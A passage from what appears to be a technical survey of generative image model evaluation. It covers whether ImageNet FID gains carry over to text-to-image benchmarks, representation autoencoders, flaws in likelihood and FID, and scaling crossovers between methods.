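The correlations are negative because lower is better for FID and higher is better for the other scores, so perfect agreement would be −1. These correlations show weak to moderate agreement between the two tasks. Judging by the squared correlations, a straight-line fit to one score accounts for between 14% and 34% of the variation in the other. ImageNet FID orders more pairs correctly than guessing, which would get about 105 of the 210 right, but not many more on GenAIBench. With only 21 models, the correlations are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for GenAIBench runs from about −0.70 to +0.07.

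Some pairs change places on all three scores:

| Latent space | ImageNet FID | GenEval | DPG-Bench | GenAIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialPE-L | 1.86 | 0.535 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SD3.5-VAE | 2.64 | 0.640 | 0.818 | 0.702 |
| DINOv2-B with REG | 1.84 | 0.608 | 0.808 | 0.702 |
| LangPE-L | 2.46 | 0.633 | 0.826 | 0.724 |

SpatialPE-L beats SD3.5-VAE on ImageNet but loses to it on text-to-image, and the same happens with DINOv2-B with REG and LangPE-L. Leng and colleagues don't explain these reversals. Guidance may have contributed, since they chose the best strength for each model on ImageNet but used the same strength for every text-to-image model.

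### Large gains and small gains

Leng and colleagues left three pixel models and MeanFlow out of the correlations because they did much worse than the latent models on both tasks, and such outliers inflate a correlation. That makes sense for comparing the best methods with each other, but someone assessing an unfamiliar method may first want to know whether it is close to the best. Including the pixel models strengthens the correlation between FID and GenEval to about −0.77, and adding MeanFlow's one-step and two-step results brings it to −0.91. So ImageNet results correctly separated these much weaker methods from the latent models, at least for training runs of this length.

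Large improvements within the latent group mostly carried over too. The team tested three VAEs in their original form and after end-to-end tuning, which adjusts the VAE together with a diffusion model. Tuning lowered the ImageNet FIDs by 1.0 to 1.9 and raised eight of the nine text-to-image scores.

Small improvements on ImageNet did not carry over to text-to-image. REG is a training technique that adds an extra token and aligns it with the features of a pretrained image encoder. It changed the ImageNet FIDs of four models by 0.12 or less. GenEval scores fell for the two models whose FID improved and rose for the two whose FID got worse.

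Differences that small may be mostly noise. When Leng and colleagues doubled the training of the model that uses FLUX.2's VAE, its GenEval score dropped from 0.675 to 0.625, although they thought the pictures looked better. Another model gained 0.047 from the same change. The text-to-image scores also don't agree closely. Across the 21 models, GenEval and GenAIBench have a correlation of 0.62, hardly stronger than the 0.56 between GenEval and ImageNet FID. So some of the apparent failure to carry over comes from the measurements. FID also has faults, which are covered in "What likelihood and FID scores miss".

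GenEval scores are also easy to raise by other means. The model with FLUX.1's VAE scored 0.559, the second-lowest of the 21. Fine-tuning it on a small dataset popular for this purpose raised its score to 0.90, above the 0.854 of the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2. The researchers suspect that such fine-tuning games the benchmark, so they left it out of their comparison.

In Leng and colleagues' results, the correlation between ImageNet FID and GenEval is about −0.72 among the 11 models with an FID between 1 and 2, stronger than for the whole group. This doesn't clearly support their claim that FID is least informative in that range, where most leading methods now score.

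The test's main limitation is that it changes the task much more than the scale. Both versions of each model have about the same size and see about 100 million training examples, counting repeats. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation might differ at other scales. The models also differ mostly in their latent space, so the results cannot show whether ImageNet would rank diffusion, GANs and normalizing flows correctly. Some of the ImageNet gaps also reflect how quickly the models learn, and Leng and colleagues expect ordinary VAEs to catch up somewhat with longer training.

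### Representation autoencoders from 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters

A second set of experiments does include larger models. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, replaced the VAE's encoder with a frozen network already trained for image understanding, such as DINOv2, and trained only a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. The resulting latent space is much larger than a VAE's. For a 256×256 image, DINOv2-B produces 256 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers, as many as the image has colour values, while Stable Diffusion's VAE produces 4,096.

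A standard diffusion Transformer did badly in this space, with an FID of 23.08 on ImageNet compared with 7.13 for the same network with the VAE. Three changes brought the FID down to 2.16. Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, then tested the same changes on text-to-image, with a different encoder called SigLIP-2:

| Change | ImageNet FID | Text-to-image |
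|---|---|---|
| Noise-schedule shift | 23.08 → 4.81 | GenEval 23.6 → 49.6 |
| Noise-augmented decoding | 4.81 → 4.28 | Helped early in training, then faded |
| Wide output head | 4.28 → 2.16 | GenEval +11.2 at 0.5 billion parameters, little from 2.4 billion |

(Tong and colleagues give GenEval out of 100, so 49.6 is the same as 0.496.)

The noise-schedule shift makes training use heavier noise. In a latent with many numbers, a given amount of noise hides less of the image, because the numbers partly repeat each other's information. Suppose 72 numbers all carry the same value, each with its own random noise. Averaging them cancels most of the noise and leaves it √72, or about 8.5, times weaker. SigLIP-2's latent has 294,912 numbers, 72 times the 4,096 for which the ordinary schedule was meant. The shift therefore replaces each noise level t with

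t′ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), where α = √(m/n),

m is the size of the latent and n is 4,096. This multiplies the ratio of noise to signal by α. With α = 8.5, a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.89. Real latents are not 72 copies of the same thing, so the example exaggerates, but it shows why the shift stayed essential. The problem comes from the size of the latent, and a larger network leaves that unchanged.

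The wide head addresses the problem of limited width, which JiT avoids by predicting the clean image. A Transformer's width is the number of values it carries for each token. If the width is below 768, the size of a DINOv2-B token, the network loses part of the velocity it has to predict. Zheng and colleagues showed this by training on a single image. With a width of 384, the network could not reproduce the image, even with 24 layers instead of 12. With a width of at least 768, it reproduced the image almost perfectly. They also proved that, in this single-image case, the average loss for width d and token size n is at least (n − d)/n, which is one half for a width of 384. The head adds a few very wide layers at the end, which takes less computation than widening the whole network.

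Tong and colleagues argue that large models no longer need the head because they are already wide enough. That explains the trend, but not why their smallest model gained 11.2 points even though its width of 1,280 already exceeds the 1,152 numbers in each SigLIP-2 token. The added parameters may also have helped. The head has 0.28 billion parameters, which makes a 0.5-billion model 56% larger but a 2.4-billion model only 12% larger. Separating the two effects would require training a 0.78-billion-parameter model without the head.

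The decoder trains on the latents of real images, but during generation it receives slightly inaccurate latents from the diffusion model. Noise-augmented decoding adds noise to the latents during decoder training, which makes the decoder more tolerant of these errors, though reconstructions lose a little detail. In the text-to-image experiments, the benefit was noticeable before about 15,000 steps and negligible by 120,000, so a short test would have overstated the technique's value. Tong and colleagues attribute the decline to the diffusion model becoming more accurate as it trains, which leaves less error for the decoder to tolerate.

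All three changes were worthwhile on ImageNet, but only one remained essential for large text-to-image models. A reader could have predicted some of this from why each change helped, but not from the FIDs alone, since the wide head roughly halved the FID and the less durable decoding trick improved it by only 11%.

### The advantage over a VAE

Tong and colleagues also compared a representation autoencoder based on SigLIP-2 with FLUX.1's VAE in diffusion models of 0.5, 2.4, 5.5 and 9.8 billion parameters. The representation autoencoder performed better at every size. At 2.4 billion parameters, it scored 49.5 on GenEval, compared with 39.6 for the VAE. This is better evidence about scale than DiffusionBench provides, because the largest model has about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

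The likely cause is that an encoder trained to understand images organises them by content, which leaves the diffusion model less to learn. Zheng and colleagues found direct support for this on ImageNet when they trained the same network on raw pixels, cut into patches of 768 values to match the size of DINOv2-B's tokens. The FID was 30.56, compared with 2.16 for DINOv2-B, so having many numbers per token is no advantage by itself. The encoder doesn't need to have learned from captions either. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 46.0 on GenEval with an encoder trained only on images, lower than with SigLIP-2 but higher than with the VAE.

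The size of the advantage depends on the fine-tuning that follows the main training. When Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small set of high-quality images, the best VAE result in one comparison was 78.2 and the worst result with a representation autoencoder was 79.4. The VAE models also began to memorise the images after 64 passes over the set, while the representation autoencoder models remained fairly stable. The training data mattered more than the latent space. With SigLIP-2, the GenEval score was 25.9 after training on web images alone, 45.1 on synthetic images alone and 49.5 on both. ImageNet experiments cannot show this effect because they all use the same images.

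FLUX.1's VAE also kept one advantage, reconstructing pictures of text much more accurately than SigLIP-2, with an FID of 0.638 compared with 1.621. GenEval does not test whether text is legible, so the VAE might still be the better choice for a system meant for posters and slides.

### How the two rankings compare

DiffusionBench includes FLUX.1's VAE and a smaller version of SigLIP-2, and ranks them in the same order as Tong and colleagues do. SigLIP-2 has the better ImageNet FID, 2.61 against 3.55, and scores higher on all three text-to-image measures. But FLUX.1's VAE has the worst ImageNet FID of the 21 models and the lowest GenEval score of the 13 that use VAEs. Ten of those 13 beat SigLIP-2 on GenEval, though only one does on GenAIBench. Tong and colleagues conclude that representation autoencoders are a stronger foundation than VAEs in general, but a comparison with one weak VAE can't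 establish that.

In most further tests, ImageNet improvements carried over to text-to-image. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added together the features from several of the encoder's layers and combined the method with REPA. On ImageNet, this reached an FID of 1.06 after 80 epochs, while the original method needed 800 epochs to reach 1.13. GenEval rose from 58.4 to 62.4. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added spare tokens, called registers, to absorb the behaviour of a small number of tokens that take on extreme values and lose information about their part of the image. The ImageNet FID improved from 5.89 to 4.58, and GenEval rose from 42.6 to 46.6 in a model with 2.4 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also report faster training on both tasks with their adapted encoders.

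These tests are less demanding than DiffusionBench. In each, a team compares its own new method with a few baselines, and a team whose method failed on text-to-image would have less reason to publish the result. The size of the gains also depends on the training recipe. Singh and colleagues measured a GenEval score of 41.7 with FLUX.1's VAE, while Leng and colleagues measured 55.9 with the same VAE and training data after fewer training steps. This 14-point difference is larger than the gain from either new method.

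ImageNet gains do not always carry over. Singh and colleagues used the original representation autoencoder to predict what a moving robot's camera would see next. On a measure of video quality where lower is better, it scored 312, worse than an earlier navigation model's 201, because details flickered from frame to frame. Their improved version, which keeps more fine detail, scored 106. For text-to-image, *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) reports that tuning the encoder for better reconstruction made the usual velocity target hard to learn, and that predicting the clean latent worked better. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a latent space that is easier for a diffusion model to learn.

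### Text-to-image trained on ImageNet alone

Moving from ImageNet to text-to-image usually changes both the pictures and the text. *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?* (Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) kept ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures and changed only the text. Its diffusion Transformer scored 0.11 on GenEval with captions of the form "An image of [category]" and 0.55 with long captions written by another model. Much of the gap between the two tasks therefore came from the captions, at least on GenEval.

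They also tried CutMix, which pastes a small picture from one category onto a picture from another and gives the result a new caption. The latent-space models trained on these composites only at high noise levels, where the pasted edges are invisible. CutMix raised GenEval from 0.51 to 0.61 for a flow-matching model in latent space but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.50 for the pixel model JiT, even though the task and pictures were the same. The researchers think the VAE smooths over the unnatural edges, while a pixel model learns them.

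The best model, with a billion parameters, scored 0.67, the same as the 12-billion-parameter FLUX-dev. It had extra help from models that score images by human preference, and those models, like the captioning model, were trained on data outside ImageNet. The smaller model was also much worse at counting, scoring 0.47 to FLUX-dev's 0.79.

Training one of these models takes about 500 hours on a single H100 processor. Leng and colleagues' text-to-image runs took roughly 10 hours on 32 H200s, or 320 processor-hours. With this little computation, many research groups can test a method on text-to-image directly instead of guessing from its ImageNet FID. But such a test may still be a poor guide to results with larger models. When Degeorge and colleagues enlarged their flow-matching model in two steps, its GenEval score went from 0.61 to 0.58 and back to 0.61. Tong and colleagues, who trained on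 a more varied set of 64 million images, saw gains from larger models up to about 6 billion parameters.

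## What likelihood and FID scores miss

Every comparison so far relies on a score, and the wrong method can rank first on a score even when the dataset and model size stay the same. Flaws in FID may explain some of the ranking reversals between ImageNet and text-to-image in DiffusionBench (see "Controlled tests of whether ImageNet gains carry over to text-to-image"). Likelihood, the score on which diffusion came last in 2016, has different flaws.

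### Good likelihood, bad pictures

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, described a model with excellent likelihood and terrible pictures. They combined a good model p with a useless model q that produces only random noise:

0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x).

On average, 99 of every 100 samples from this mixture are noise. But the mixture gives every test image a probability of at least 0.01 · p(x), so adding the noise lowers the log likelihood by at most log 100, which is 4.61 nats or 6.64 bits for the whole image.

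A model that outputs a PixelRNN sample 1% of the time and noise the other 99% would add at most about seven bits to the roughly 9,200 that PixelRNN needs to encode an average CIFAR-10 image. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the score would rise from 3.00 bits per dimension to at most 3.002, which is still better than Gated PixelCNN's 3.03. The increase per dimension is even smaller for larger images.

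A model can also produce good samples but have poor likelihood. A lookup table of training photographs, for example, produces perfect pictures but gives unseen test images almost no probability. If q is such a table, a mixture that draws 99% of its samples from q and 1% from any other model will produce real-looking images at least 99% of the time. Its log-likelihood will again be at most 4.61 nats lower than that model's.

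Likelihood still matters for some tasks. The noisy mixture would compress photographs well. It could also fill in missing pixels, because p assigns the visible part of a real photograph a much higher probability than q does, so p determines the rest. Theis and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a model on the task they want it for.

"A note on the evaluation of generative models" tested the sample-based likelihood estimates that had put the first GAN slightly ahead of the first diffusion model on MNIST. Real digits scored 243 nats, while a trivial model that sorted the training digits into 10,000 groups and output the group averages scored 313. Because the method ranks blurry averages above real digits, its scores provide very little evidence about whether GANs or diffusion models are better.

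### How FID depends on the measurement

FID scores the generated images directly, so the noisy mixture would do very badly. But it reduces each set of images to the means and covariances of 2,048 features. With a single feature, the formula becomes

FID = (m − m_w)² + (s − s_w)²,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation for the generated images, and m_w and s_w those for the real ones. Suppose the feature is 0 for half of the real images and 2 for the other half, so that its mean and standard deviation are both 1. A generator whose feature follows a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect FID of 0, even though many of its images fall between the two real groups.

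FID's features come from a classifier trained to separate ImageNet's categories, which makes them less suitable for other pictures. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) investigated why FID and people rank models differently on such pictures. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that the 2022 paper found FID sensitive to how well the generated images match ImageNet's mix of categories, a sensitivity that can make FID misleading on a dataset of faces.

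FID can also change a great deal when the pictures look the same. The first row below comes from Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, and the others from Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*:

| Images | Change | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 10,000 images instead of 50,000 | 0.85 → 4.13 |
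| Real faces | Different software for resizing | 0 → 4.3 |
| Real faces | Saved as JPEG files at quality 75 | 0 → about 21 |
| Generated churches | Saved as JPEG files at quality 87 | 4.00 → 3.48 |

The FID of real photographs is about 41,000 divided by the number of images, so even a perfect generator would score about 4 with 10,000 samples. Increasing the sample from 50,000 to 100,000 images should lower FID by about 0.4. DiT's usual score is 2.27, and Vashist and colleagues measured 1.92 with 100,000 samples.

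JPEG compression improved the FID score of the generated church images because the training photographs were also JPEGs, and compression gave the generated images some of the same invisible traces. Parmar and colleagues found that JPEG compression affects FID more when images are smaller. They also showed that the choice of resizing software can change which model scores best. Competing methods on the face dataset typically differed by less than 1 FID point.

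These problems matter most when people compare scores from different papers. Within one paper, every model is usually scored with the same number of samples and the same software, so the errors may largely cancel out. The choice of features can still distort comparisons within a paper, because it can favour one family of models over another.

### Training classifiers on generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same category. They trained a classifier on the generated images and tested it on real photographs. If a generator has captured what the categories look like, including their variety, the classifier should do about as well as one trained on real images. This is the test in which VQ-VAE-2 beat BigGAN-deep. These are the results at 256×256,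 with FID for comparison:

| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 2.47 |
| The same photographs, compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9% | 8.69 |
| Generated by VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 38.05 |
| Generated by BigGAN-deep, setting with the best accuracy | 42.7% | 11.78 |
| Generated by BigGAN-deep, setting with the best FID | 39.1% | 7.42 |

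BigGAN-deep's best images score better on FID than real photographs compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2, although the restored photographs look nearly identical to the originals. A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas in the test set, while one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images did not fail completely on any class.

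The families ranked differently on CIFAR-10, where classifiers trained on images from two GANs reached 71.9% and 76.4% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for PixelCNN. The ImageNet models were newer and much larger, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader of the CIFAR-10 results would have expected GANs to do better on ImageNet too.

Classification accuracy is also an imperfect measure. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that copied its training set would score as well as the real data. Their results also changed when they added generated images to the real ones instead of replacing them. Only images from BigGAN-deep, at settings that reduce variety, then helped, and they raised top-five accuracy (how often the correct label is among the classifier's top five guesses) by only about 0.2%. Adding VQ-VAE-2's images made the classifier worse.

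### People and FID disagree about diffusion

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) measured realism directly by paying more than 1,000 people to judge, one image at a time, whether an image was real or generated. The generated images came from 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, or pictures of bedrooms or faces. The study gathered 207,000 answers and ranked the models by how often people were wrong. If a generator were perfect, people could only guess and would be wrong 50% of the time.

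People found diffusion models' images the most realistic on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, and about as realistic as GANs' images on faces. Yet GANs often had better FIDs. On ImageNet, people misjudged whether images were real or generated 16% of the time with BigGAN, 27% with Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model and 29% with DiT.

In a 2020 comparison on 256×256 bedroom images, StyleGAN had a clearly better FID than the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues. When Stein and colleagues tested both methods on that dataset, people trying to tell generated images from real ones were wrong 27% of the time with diffusion and 22% with StyleGAN. The margin of error is about 2 points for each, so diffusion's lead is uncertain, but there is no sign of the large disadvantage it had by FID. The apparent advantage of GANs at higher resolution may therefore have come partly from the use of FID.

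FID also measures variety, which people cannot judge from single images, but a lack of variety does not always explain diffusion models' worse FIDs. On ImageNet, Stein and colleagues found that GigaGAN's images were much less varied than those of most diffusion models, yet GigaGAN had a better FID. When they kept FID's formula but took the features from DINOv2 instead of Inception-v3, the scores agreed much better with people's judgments. A different distance that does not assume the features follow a bell curve gave nearly the same rankings as FID's formula, so the features seem to have been the main problem.

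FID agreed strongly with human judgments on CIFAR-10 but not on the three datasets of larger images, so checking the score only on CIFAR-10 would have been misleading. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) may help explain the difference. It reports that FID tends to be reliable when the real images are concentrated in the feature space. When the real images are more spread out, the score can get worse as samples improve.

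### Generators that beat real photographs

On ImageNet, FID compares generated images with the training photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that real validation photographs score 1.68. Many recent generators get lower, and so better, scores, though people can still tell their images from real ones.

Yang and colleagues went further and trained generators to minimise FID itself. This had seemed impractical because a reliable score needs tens of thousands of images, far more than fit into one training step. Their program keeps running averages of the features from earlier steps and uses only the newest 1,024 images to adjust the network. They also tried features from other networks, and judged the results with a new score, FDr⁶:

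FDr⁶ = average over six networks of [distance(generated, training) / distance(validation, training)].

Real validation photographs score exactly 1, and a score of 2 means that generated images are twice as far from the training photographs, on average. These are the results for a small version of Pixel MeanFlow:

| Features used for the extra training | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 13.70 |
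| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP-2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP-2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| (Real validation photographs) | 1.68 | 1.00 |

A model with a record FID can still be a worse model. Training on SigLIP-2's features more than doubled FID, but the researchers thought it gave objects better structure than training on FID did. For the largest JiT model, which they converted from many steps to one, training on FID improved FID from 1.97 to 0.72 but worsened FDr⁶ from 7.66 to 10.18.

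The new score, FDr⁶, can be optimised in the same way, since the best recipe trains on three of its six networks. Some of the gain seems real. On CLIP, one of the networks left out of training, the small model's distance fell from 23 to 10 times that of the validation photographs. People also preferred the improved models to the originals, though they still preferred real photographs to images from even the strongest generator. *FeaTok* (2026) already uses FDr⁶ for its main results and reports FID in an appendix.

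Vashist and colleagues object to using one number for both realism and variety. Their Chamfer distance uses features f from DINOv2 and measures each separately:

d(A, B) = average over a in A of min_b ‖f(a) − f(b)‖, with b in B.

If A is the generated set and B the real one, d is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, a measure of realism. Swapping the sets measures how well the generator covers the real images. Lower is better for both:

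| Model | FID | Realism | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DiT, 250 steps | 1.92 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| Improved MeanFlow, one step | 1.48 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Priming-L, one step | 0.93 | 60.7 | 54.1 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT are nearly tied on FID but far apart on the new measures, which supports those who thought StyleGAN-XL's pictures looked worse than its FID suggested. The one-step models beat DiT on FID but are slightly behind it on both other measures, so claims that one-step generation has caught up may be premature. But FID with DINOv2 features puts Priming-L ahead of DiT, so the replacements for FID also rank models differently from each other. And a generator that copied the real photographs would get a perfect realism score.

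### CIFAR-10 near its limit

CIFAR-10 leaves little room for improvement even when people judge the images. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, people trying to tell real images from generated ones were wrong 44% of the time with the two best models, both diffusion models, and 40% with StyleGAN-XL. A 32×32 image has too few pixels to show most of the faults that reveal a larger image as generated. So matching the best CIFAR-10 results no longer shows whether a new method is good or very good.

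Small differences near this limit can easily come from tuning, as Lucic and colleagues found for GANs. They can also come from memorisation, because FID normally compares generated images with the training set, so copying that set improves the score. Stein and colleagues found exact copies of CIFAR-10 training images in the output of most of the 13 models they tested, and stronger models tended to copy more. They found no conclusive evidence of exact copying on the larger datasets. An improvement on CIFAR-10 could therefore reflect an ability to memorise 50,000 small images, which would be little use with billions of images.

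Memorisation is also hard to detect. A common check is to show each generated image beside the training image closest to it, measured pixel by pixel. But Theis and colleagues found that shifting a CIFAR-10 image by two pixels can make this search return a different picture. Stein and colleagues examined three automatic measures of memorisation and found none of them reliable. Likelihood on held-out images gives some protection, since copying training images does not make unseen ones more probable. However, CIFAR-10's test set contains near-duplicates of its training images.

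### The case for a cheap shared score

Researchers knew about many of these faults and kept using FID, with some justification. Heusel and colleagues could calculate it after every 1,000 training steps to see whether a GAN was still improving. Vashist and colleagues can calculate it for 50,000 generated images in about ten seconds once the features are available. In 2019, the classifier test took about 10 hours and cost about $15 per model, and the study with human judges needed a thousand paid participants. Parmar and colleagues point out that a team can't run a large user study on each of the hundreds of versions it tries during development, and that small differences in procedure make results from different studies hard to compare.

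Large improvements in FID have also usually reflected better samples. The best CIFAR-10 score fell from 24.8 in 2017, in the paper that introduced FID, to about 2, and by 2023 people could barely tell the best samples from real pictures. FID is most dependable for comparing versions of the same model. When Vashist and colleagues increased the number of sampling steps for Inductive Moment Matching from one to eight, FID fell from 8.11 to 1.69, and their measures of realism and coverage improved with each increase. Between model families, even a large gap can mislead. VQ-VAE-2 had an FID of 38 against BigGAN-deep's 12, yet its images were better for training a classifier.

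## How the better method at small scale can lose at large scale

Even using a score without FID's flaws, researchers could pick the wrong method for a large system, because the method that does worse in a small run may improve faster with compute. Researchers call the scale at which it overtakes the other method a crossover.

### Where two power laws cross

Let x be training compute in units of 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and suppose that two methods have these excess, or reducible, losses:

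A: x^−0.10

B: 1.5 · x^−0.15

At x = 1, B's excess loss is 50% higher than A's. But every tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of B's excess loss and only 21% of A's. The two are equal when

x^0.05 = 1.5, so x = 1.5^(1/0.05) = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,300,

which is 3.3×10²⁰ FLOPs, or roughly what the largest GAT used on ImageNet.

| Training compute in FLOPs | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B |
|---|---|---|
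| 10¹⁷ | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3.3×10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 10²¹ | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10²² | 0.32 | 0.27 |

One small run of each method shows the 1.5 but not the exponents. The first row of the table is therefore consistent with B overtaking A soon, much later or never.

Even with several runs, the crossover is hard to locate. It is at x = r^(1/g), where r is the ratio of the losses at x = 1 and g is the gap between the exponents, so a small error in g moves it a long way. With a gap of 0.06 instead of 0.05, B overtakes at x ≈ 860. With a gap of 0.04, it overtakes at x ≈ 25,000, which is almost thirty times as large.

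A wider range of scales reduces this error. Suppose a team runs each method at two scales, and each measured excess loss has an independent error of about 1%. The error in the exponent gap is then about 0.02 / ln R, where R is the ratio of the larger compute budget to the smaller. With R = 10 this is 0.009, nearly as large as the error in the example. With R = 1,000 it is 0.003, which narrows the crossover to between about 2,100 and 5,500 times the smaller budget. But the larger runs would then need 10²⁰ FLOPs each, almost a third of the compute at the crossover, so locating a crossover accurately takes experiments fairly close to it.

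### Xiao's crossovers, and the run that happens once

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) reports several crossovers in language models. One experiment compared a standard Transformer with a version that had a different activation function, stronger weight decay (which steadily shrinks the network's weights) and gradients rescaled to a standard size. The modified version did better in small runs and was less sensitive to the learning rate. At 2–3×10²⁰ FLOPs, the standard version overtook it, and Xiao could not explain why.

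Xiao also checked whether a scaling law could have predicted the crossover. Power laws fitted to five runs of each version, using up to 4×10¹⁹ FLOPs, predicted it at 4–5×10²¹ FLOPs, but it actually occurred at 13 to 25 times less compute. A developer who trusted this forecast when planning a run of 10²¹ FLOPs would have chosen the worse version.

On a small dataset, a team can correct such a mistake by training both versions at full size and comparing them on held-out data. It can't do this when the largest run uses up the whole budget. Xiao gives the example of a model with 100 billion parameters whose developers need to choose between a gradient limit of 1 and a limit of 2. Comparing even these two settings directly would mean training the model twice. The team can instead test at larger and larger scales until the ranking reverses or it feels confident enough to risk the full run on one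 version.

Xiao expects crossovers to be common. For every compute budget, a developer must choose the network's width and depth, the amount of data, the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay. A scaling rule sets how these choices change as the budget grows. Since nobody knows the best rule, a team's rule is probably a little wrong, and another rule can overtake it at some larger scale. This argument shows that crossovers are likely between scaling rules, but not between any two particular methods, because one method can be ahead at every practical scale.

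Toy datasets can also favor techniques that limit overfitting, because a network can fit a set as small as CIFAR-10's 50,000 images almost perfectly. Training large language models is usually limited by compute rather than data, so they hardly overfit. Xiao found that a standard penalty on large weights raised an ImageNet classifier's test accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4%, but left the loss of a 151-million-parameter language model almost unchanged, at 2.975 compared with 2.980. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was close to the highest at which training remained stable, whereas for language models it was far below that limit.

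Image generators trained on billions of pictures should resemble the language models in this respect. Ho and colleagues turned off dropout, which also reduces overfitting, when they moved from CIFAR-10 to larger photographs. A new method that wins on CIFAR-10 because it overfits less may have no advantage on web-scale data. Xiao notes that the older rules could matter again if compute keeps growing but the supply of good data doesn't.

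### A different winner from 100 images upwards

The number of training images alone can determine which family of image generators performs best. In *PhysicsBench*, Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026) trained a diffusion model, a VAE, a VQ-VAE and six GANs on 128×128 pictures of jet-engine brackets, car wheels and cars. They used 50, 100, 200 or 500 training images because engineers often have no more than that.

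With 50 images, the VAE ranked first on all three kinds of picture. With 100 or more, the diffusion model ranked best overall. The ranking combined FID with measures of variety and other properties. Lee and colleagues trained every model three times with different random seeds, and the same models ranked first each time.

The result fits the usual view that diffusion needs more data than a VAE, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data. Every model could make up to 1,000 passes through its training set, so a larger set also allowed more training steps. Each model also kept the settings from its original paper, which were chosen for much larger datasets, so a diffusion model tuned for 50 images might have beaten the VAE.

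With 500 images of wheels, even the top-ranked model produced poor pictures, with an FID of about 143. The crossover occurs at a scale far below even MNIST, so it doesn't show what happens between CIFAR-10 and a billion images. But the best model depended on the amount of data in six of the benchmark's seven tasks, which include predicting stresses and airflow.

### Improvements whose value grows with compute

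Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined which past improvements to language models became more valuable with scale. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 8 means the newer method needs an eighth of the older method's compute to reach the same loss.

The most important case was the change from the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer. A modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder target of 2.5. Extending the trend to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. The Transformer was already ahead in the small runs, but a small test would have greatly understated its advantage. If it had started slightly behind and gained on the LSTM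 at the same rate, a small test would have shown the LSTM to be better.

Most other improvements gave about the same gain at every scale the team tested. Changes to activation functions, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedules usually gave less than a factor of two each. A Transformer with older versions of these components had almost the same slope as a modern one. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them predicts a 21.7-fold total gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Combining the reported gains from several small-scale improvements can therefore overestimate their total effect, even if each gain is real.

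Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The value of both changes depends on scale. The estimate relies on long extrapolations, since their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Still, the measured growth from 7.9 to 29 shows that a method's advantage can vary too much with scale to be summarized in one number.

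### How far diffusion is behind for text

Several careful measurements of the compute gap between diffusion and autoregressive language models have given different results. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens in a text, so it can generate several tokens at once. In a widely cited study, Shen Nie and colleagues estimated that such a model needs about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood.

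Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found that masked diffusion needed 16 times the compute of an autoregressive model, and lowered that to 14 times with a less noisy training loss. A version of diffusion that replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them needed 23 times the compute, and a hybrid designed for faster generation needed 32 times.

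In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, reported much smaller gaps. They trained about 1,700 models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs each, and changed both the score and the design:

| Diffusion model | Compute needed, relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored with the usual bound | 17.8 |
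| The same models, scored with exact likelihood | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 |
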